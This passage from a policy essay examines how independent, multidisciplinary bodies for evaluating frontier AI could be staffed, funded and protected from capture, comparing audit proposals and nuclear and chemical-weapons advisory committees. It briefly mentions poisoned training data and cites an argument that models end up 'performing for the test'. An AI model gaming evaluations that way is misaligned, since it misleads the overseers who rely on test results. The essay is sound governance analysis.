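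Faster procedures also can't help much if few people come. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme that began in December 2025, had brought in only 10 people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). By then, it had been recruiting cybersecurity specialists for several weeks. The executive order told officials to expand the programme.

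Security clearances add a delay that money can't remove. A background check can take months, and a new employee can't work on classified tests until it is finished. A machine learning researcher who joins on a two-year secondment and waits six months for a clearance would be a quarter of the way through before starting on those tests, and developers may have released several new models in the meantime. Some good candidates will never get a clearance, for example because they aren't citizens. CAISSI's unclassified evaluations avoid part of this problem, since people can start on them at once, but separating them from classified work also means that the staff who know most about a model may not be allowed to know why an intelligence agency is worried about it.

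The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (late October 2026) argues that the government is losing the ability to do this work and must start rebuilding its expertise now. Events at CAISSI support at least part of the argument. The Associated Press reports that staff have left, that the center's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, and that the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also run the center since then. New specialists can replace the knowledge lost when colleagues leave, but they need time to learn how past tests worked. A permanent director would make them easier to recruit.

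### Independence is a different problem

A highly skilled team can still produce an untrustworthy assessment if someone with an interest in the result can change it or keep it secret. Hiring more skilled people doesn't solve this, and may make a biased assessment more convincing.

The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money.

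The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would make sure the US kept its lead.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reports that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. A Commerce official said that the Commerce Secretary had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI six months earlier. This may be the arrangement that the Associated Press later described as informal.

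Neither report says that anyone has altered a finding. CAISSI already answered to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, so the move changes less than it might seem to. AISI is just as close to the top of its own government. It has been part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026, and its chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

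Each body's publications are a better guide to its independence than its institutional position. AISI published a report on its own failure in July. CAISSI suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance on methods, including advice on handling incidents during tests and a draft on uplift studies that is now open for comment. This guidance is useful to other testers, but the public can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

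CAISI's mission is another reason for caution, because the center is supposed to find dangers in American AI systems and also protect American companies from what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation. In a presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy first among the center's aims. A report that a leading American model is unsafe would make that harder. The center's evaluators might handle this conflict honestly every time, but readers would have more reason to believe their results if a different office promoted adoption.

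The NSA has a different kind of conflict, because under the order it helps to build the test and then decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the position to catch its mistakes, and proposes government-funded research centres as assessors. This objection applies even if the NSA's staff are the most skilled in the country at judging hacking ability, because it concerns who checks their work.

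Evaluators also need independence from developers, which can conflict with the need for skill. The people who know most about the newest models have usually worked at the companies that make them, as several of AISI's leaders have, and some may hope to return. Because testing is voluntary, government bodies depend on developers for access, much as hired evaluators do. METR's investigation shows that an outside team can publish embarrassing findings about a company that gave it access, although METR relied on OpenAI for the records.

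## What would a multidisciplinary evaluation body look like?

An evaluation body needs people from several fields, but it also needs someone to choose them, decide what they may see, pay them and act on what they find. Existing proposals differ more on these arrangements than on which professions to include.

### Why one team isn't enough

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists six requirements for outside scrutiny of AI, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. The paper argues that language models are so complex and have so many uses that no single team could answer every relevant question. To assess biosecurity risks, for instance, a team probably needs experience in countering biological weapons and an understanding of the harm different pathogens cause.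 Only a few government bodies may have people with this expertise, which makes them difficult to hire.

This is a good argument for drawing on many fields, but it doesn't show that every team has to be mixed. Several specialised teams could together cover the risks, as long as somebody checks for gaps.

Under ASPIRE, assessors would study a model at several stages and be able to modify it. Developers would supply enough money and computing power, but would give up some control over who the assessors are and what they earn, which questions and methods they use, what they can see, and what happens to their results. A developer that keeps control of just one of these may be able to block an unwelcome finding. For example, a developer that lets someone else pick the assessors can still deny them access to the model it is worried about.

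### A lead auditor with specialists

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. Private auditors would check developers' claims about safety and security against confidential evidence. They would need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and further expertise for specialised subjects such as CBRN weapons. Few organisations have all this expertise, so a lead auditor would bring in subcontractors or form a consortium, and be responsible for the whole audit.

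The lead auditor would also look for gaps between the specialists' work. One firm might check whether thieves could copy the model while another tests its behaviour, and neither might look for poisoned training data. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access was a gap of this kind. The lead auditor might also put its name on work done entirely by a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

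Auditors would see more as the risk and the required level of confidence rise. They might get the model's weights, a version without safeguards, incident reports and minutes of meetings, and they could interview staff. The scheme has four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 relies less on the company's word and is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
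- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against it. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would include endorsements for specialties, so a customer could see whether an auditor was competent to assess, for example, biological risk.

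(Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from the scheme. The leaders consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked the development of audit protocols seventh in importance for AI security, well behind information sharing, which came second.)

A simpler combination already exists. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint service from AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and the AI certification company AIUC. It combines an examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, thinks audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every aspect of a system. Even together, the two groups would probably lack some subject specialists, such as virologists.

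The companies that signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 might still consider such a team sufficient. The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but, as Desai points out, doesn't say who qualifies.

### A clearinghouse for audits

The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal clearinghouse to stop developers from picking their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit private audit firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The four main recommendations cover who audits and who pays, but not what auditors may see or what a developer must do after a bad result.

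Neutral assignment could also help with the shortage of specialists. A clearinghouse with every audit's due date could spread the audits of biological risks over the year and send the same virologist to several of them. Developers that hire separately cannot coordinate this.

The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse directly overseeing the auditors would itself be a federal body, so political pressure could still reach them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would avoid some of that pressure by having an independent non-profit run a pooled fund. Assessors would need strong internal security and a record of red teaming, among other criteria. A virology laboratory has no red-teaming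 record, so it would probably have to work under a firm that has one.

### Advisory boards and research centres

Özcan and colleagues want specialists to work alongside government AI institutes on threat models and tests, instead of giving occasional advice. They suggest building scientific boards into the institutes, like the one that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments could also pair the institutes with security agencies, which would contribute classified data. The institutes would then turn secret findings into guidance that other countries and regulators could use.

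The Federation of American Scientists suggests a narrower group of assessors for Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would appoint research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Agencies with clearances would still make the final decision. Under a separate proposal, NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

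These centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity, which suits a test that covers only hacking, but they are less independent of the government. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, sponsors one of the centres on the Federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre might find it awkward to tell the NSA that its test is flawed.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Who chooses them | What they may see | Who pays | What follows from a finding |
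|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | Outsiders from many fields | Not the developer alone | Models at several stages | Developers, without full control | Outsiders learn of it, and it informs training and release |
| Frontier AI auditing | A lead auditor with specialists | Developers for now, under standard terms | Models, records and staff, depending on the risk | Developers, until a better arrangement exists | A report to the board and sometimes regulators |
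| Clearinghouse | Accredited audit firms | The clearinghouse | Not in the main recommendations | Developers that opt in | Not in the main recommendations |
| Boards in AI institutes | Scientists from the fields of harm | The institute's head, if it copies the OPCW | Classified data, if paired with security agencies | Presumably the government | Advice and guidance |
| Research centres for the order | Mostly computing specialists | The Defense Department | The classified hacking test | The government | Cleared agencies decide |

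### How reactor and chemical weapons experts work

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has reviewed the safety of nuclear reactors since the 1950s. By law it can have up to 15 members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints them for four-year terms, and they have come from fields such as reactor physics, materials, cooling systems and risk analysis. The commission's engineers first examine an application in detail. A subcommittee with the relevant knowledge then questions them and the applicant, and the full committee writes a letter to the commission.

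Members who disagree can add comments to the letter under their own names. The commission's staff normally reply in writing, so a reader can see what the committee advised, who objected and what the staff did about it. The commission makes the final decision.

This openness followed a dispute over a reactor planned near Detroit. In 1956 the committee advised that there wasn't enough information to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, approved construction anyway and withheld the report. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications, except for classified material.

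The law protects the committee's existence better than its resources. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on novel or noteworthy issues.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, mostly chemists and scientists in related fields. Member states nominate candidates, and the organisation's director-general appoints them for three years, with a limit of two consecutive terms. Board members serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. For subjects that need more specialised knowledge, such as the overlap between chemistry and biology, the director-general sets up temporary working groups that include outside experts.

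The board advises, and the organisation's own staff carry out inspections. The director-general responds to the board's reports, and member states decide whether to change the rules. The reports generally give the board's agreed view without showing which members disagreed, so readers learn less about dissent from them than from the reactor committee's letters.

An AI body could copy the working groups from one and the signed comments from the other. It would need a wider range of members than either, because an AI assessment often has to cover the system and the attacker together. The reactor committee mainly judges whether machinery will fail, and the commission describes the attackers a plant must withstand in a separate, largely secret document.

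### Can a committee keep up?

A committee that meets every few weeks seems badly suited to products that change every month. ASPIRE recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, about as long as OpenAI had spent evaluating GPT-4. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) says frontier AI now ships every six months, so following that recommendation would delay each model until its successor was ready.

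Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents when they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level if the facts behind it changed. If a model changes monthly, a yearly test covers one version in 12 and quarterly tests cover four of the 12, so a certificate without such conditions would usually describe a model that is no longer in use.

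This answers much of the objection, because a committee doesn't have to approve every update. It can decide which changes are serious enough to need a specialist and leave the rest to engineers. But there is no agreement on how much a model's abilities must change to trigger a new review, and setting that threshold requires domain expertise.

Speed also depends on where assessors work. Taylor, who helped start the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, says the early team should have worked inside and alongside the developers but lacked the money and access. Taylor notes that Hugging Face detected and contained July's attack five days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident, which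 arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and has long limited how many years each can stay at one site. An AI body could rotate its evaluators too, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the developer's systems, and replacements would be hard to find because there are few specialists.

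### Breadth and secrecy

The more professions an evaluation body of fixed size includes, the fewer people it can have from each. President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could have one specialist each in machine learning, cybersecurity, virology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, power grids, psychology, crime, intelligence and law. But no other member could check the virologist's work, and one cybersecurity specialist could not test a dozen AI agents.

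The usual solution is for a board with broad expertise to supervise teams of specialists, as the reactor committee does with the commission's engineers. The board's members need to know enough to question the teams, which is closer to interactional expertise than to the ability to do the work. The board also has to draw on its specialists' knowledge, which one of RAND's mixed teams may have failed to do.

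Secrecy restricts membership further, because the best-qualified person may lack a clearance or work for a rival company. It can also prevent outsiders from checking whether a body has the right members. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House discussed its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the President to release it. The companies facing evaluation could therefore comment on a framework that independent biologists and criminologists could not read.

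Taylor would add a public set of tests alongside the classified ones. In response to fears that this would help attackers, Taylor points to cryptography, where the US publishes the algorithms that protect its own systems. Those algorithms stay secure because users keep their keys secret. The comparison works for some tests, but questions about weapons can themselves reveal secrets. An evaluation body could keep those questions secret and still publish its methods, members and disagreements.

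Company secrets are easier to handle. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, as companies do when they plan a merger. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an auditor can test a developer's model without either side seeing everything the other has. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google DeepMind in which AVERI, Brundage's organisation, used one. An enclave can keep a model's weights from leaking, but it can't protect classified information that an auditor already knows, so nuclear specialists would still need clearances.

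### Who controls the assessors?

An evaluation body can gradually come to serve the companies it assesses, a process political scientists call capture. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may threaten that independence. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, all paying equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each. To keep each below 10%, it would have to earn more than half its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recognise that there may be too few frontier developers for auditors to meet the usual limits, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

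AVERI took no payment for the DeepMind audit and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. This removes one source of pressure, but donors, who have their own interests, would have to fund a much larger programme. With a clearinghouse, an auditor's income would not depend on any one client's opinion of the auditor. If the fees are voluntary, however, developers can still threaten to leave. Losing one of five equal contributors would cut the clearinghouse's income by a fifth, and that risk could influence the standards it sets.

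Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the leading developers would fund, modelled on the organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. It would test models that companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Such a body could probably pay well enough to recruit good specialists, but its members would need protection from dismissal by the companies that fund it.

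An evaluation body can also be captured through the experts it hires. Most people who understand frontier AI safety work for the developers (Fortune, 2026), and many of them own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's supervision. Including specialists from outside computing helps reduce the risk of capture, because a virologist at a public laboratory, for example, is less likely to own shares in an AI company or want a job at one.

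### What access doesn't prove

Even independent experts with full access can reach a wrong conclusion. Leading AI companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the objection to relying on that promise.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* argues that the value of a test result depends on the claim it is meant to support. Auditors with full access to a model could run a multiple-choice virology test correctly and still have little evidence that the model would not help a beginner grow a virus. The evaluation body needs someone who can notice this gap between the test and the claim, in this case probably a biologist.

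Models and companies also adapt to tests. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the same competition and incentives shape both AI products and the measurements of them, and that models end up performing for the test. Access to more of the developer's own tests would not correct this.

Assessors therefore need the freedom to choose their methods. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of confirming ones the company picked. Anderljung and colleagues want several teams to attack the same model independently, with rewards for those that expose flaws. Both ideas would work better with people from different professions, since five teams of programmers may all overlook the same biological question. Neither would remove the underlying difficulty of building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, which is still notoriously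 hard according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

### A standing body or a technical core?

An evaluation body can combine the professions in two basic ways. It can be a standing mixed body, with specialists from several fields as permanent members, or it can have a technical core of machine learning and security staff who call in other specialists when they need them, as in the Carnegie Mellon proposal for red teams.

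| Objection | Standing mixed body | Technical core with specialists on call |
|---|---|---|
| Models change too fast | Members have to meet, so it is slow | Testing can continue daily, but finding a specialist takes time |
| Breadth dilutes depth | It may have only one person from each field | It is strong in computing and can find the right specialist for each job |
| Secrecy limits membership | Members can get clearances in advance | A new specialist may have to wait for one |
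| Companies may capture it | Fixed terms and published dissent protect members | The core can avoid specialists who cause trouble |
| Access is not evidence | Specialists can question the test before it runs | The core may not notice that it is testing the wrong thing |

The last row matters most, because a core can call a virologist only after it notices that it needs one. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers recognise 70% of the problems that need a virologist, and that a well-chosen virologist solves 90% of those. Together they solve 63% of the problems. A standing body's general microbiologist sees every problem but, being less specialised, solves only 75%. If the engineers recognised 90% of the problems, the core would solve 81%, more than the standing body. The two designs solve the same share when the engineers recognise about 83%.

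Nobody seems to have measured how often engineers on real assessment teams ask for help, although it would be fairly easy. Researchers could give them a set of draft assessments, some with hidden biological errors, and count the requests.

For now, combining the two designs is safer than using either alone. Both the reactor committee and the chemical weapons board already work with separate technical staff. For AI, a small standing panel could approve the risk models and the list of changes that require a specialist. Engineers would run the tests and call in specialists who already had contracts and, where necessary, clearances. The panel would review the conclusions before a major release. Members who disagreed would sign dissents, and the developer would have a deadline to reply.

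The panel would need the right to call a specialist even when the engineers saw no reason to. It would also need the right to publish its advice if the developer or the government ignored it, which the reactor committee lacked in 1956.
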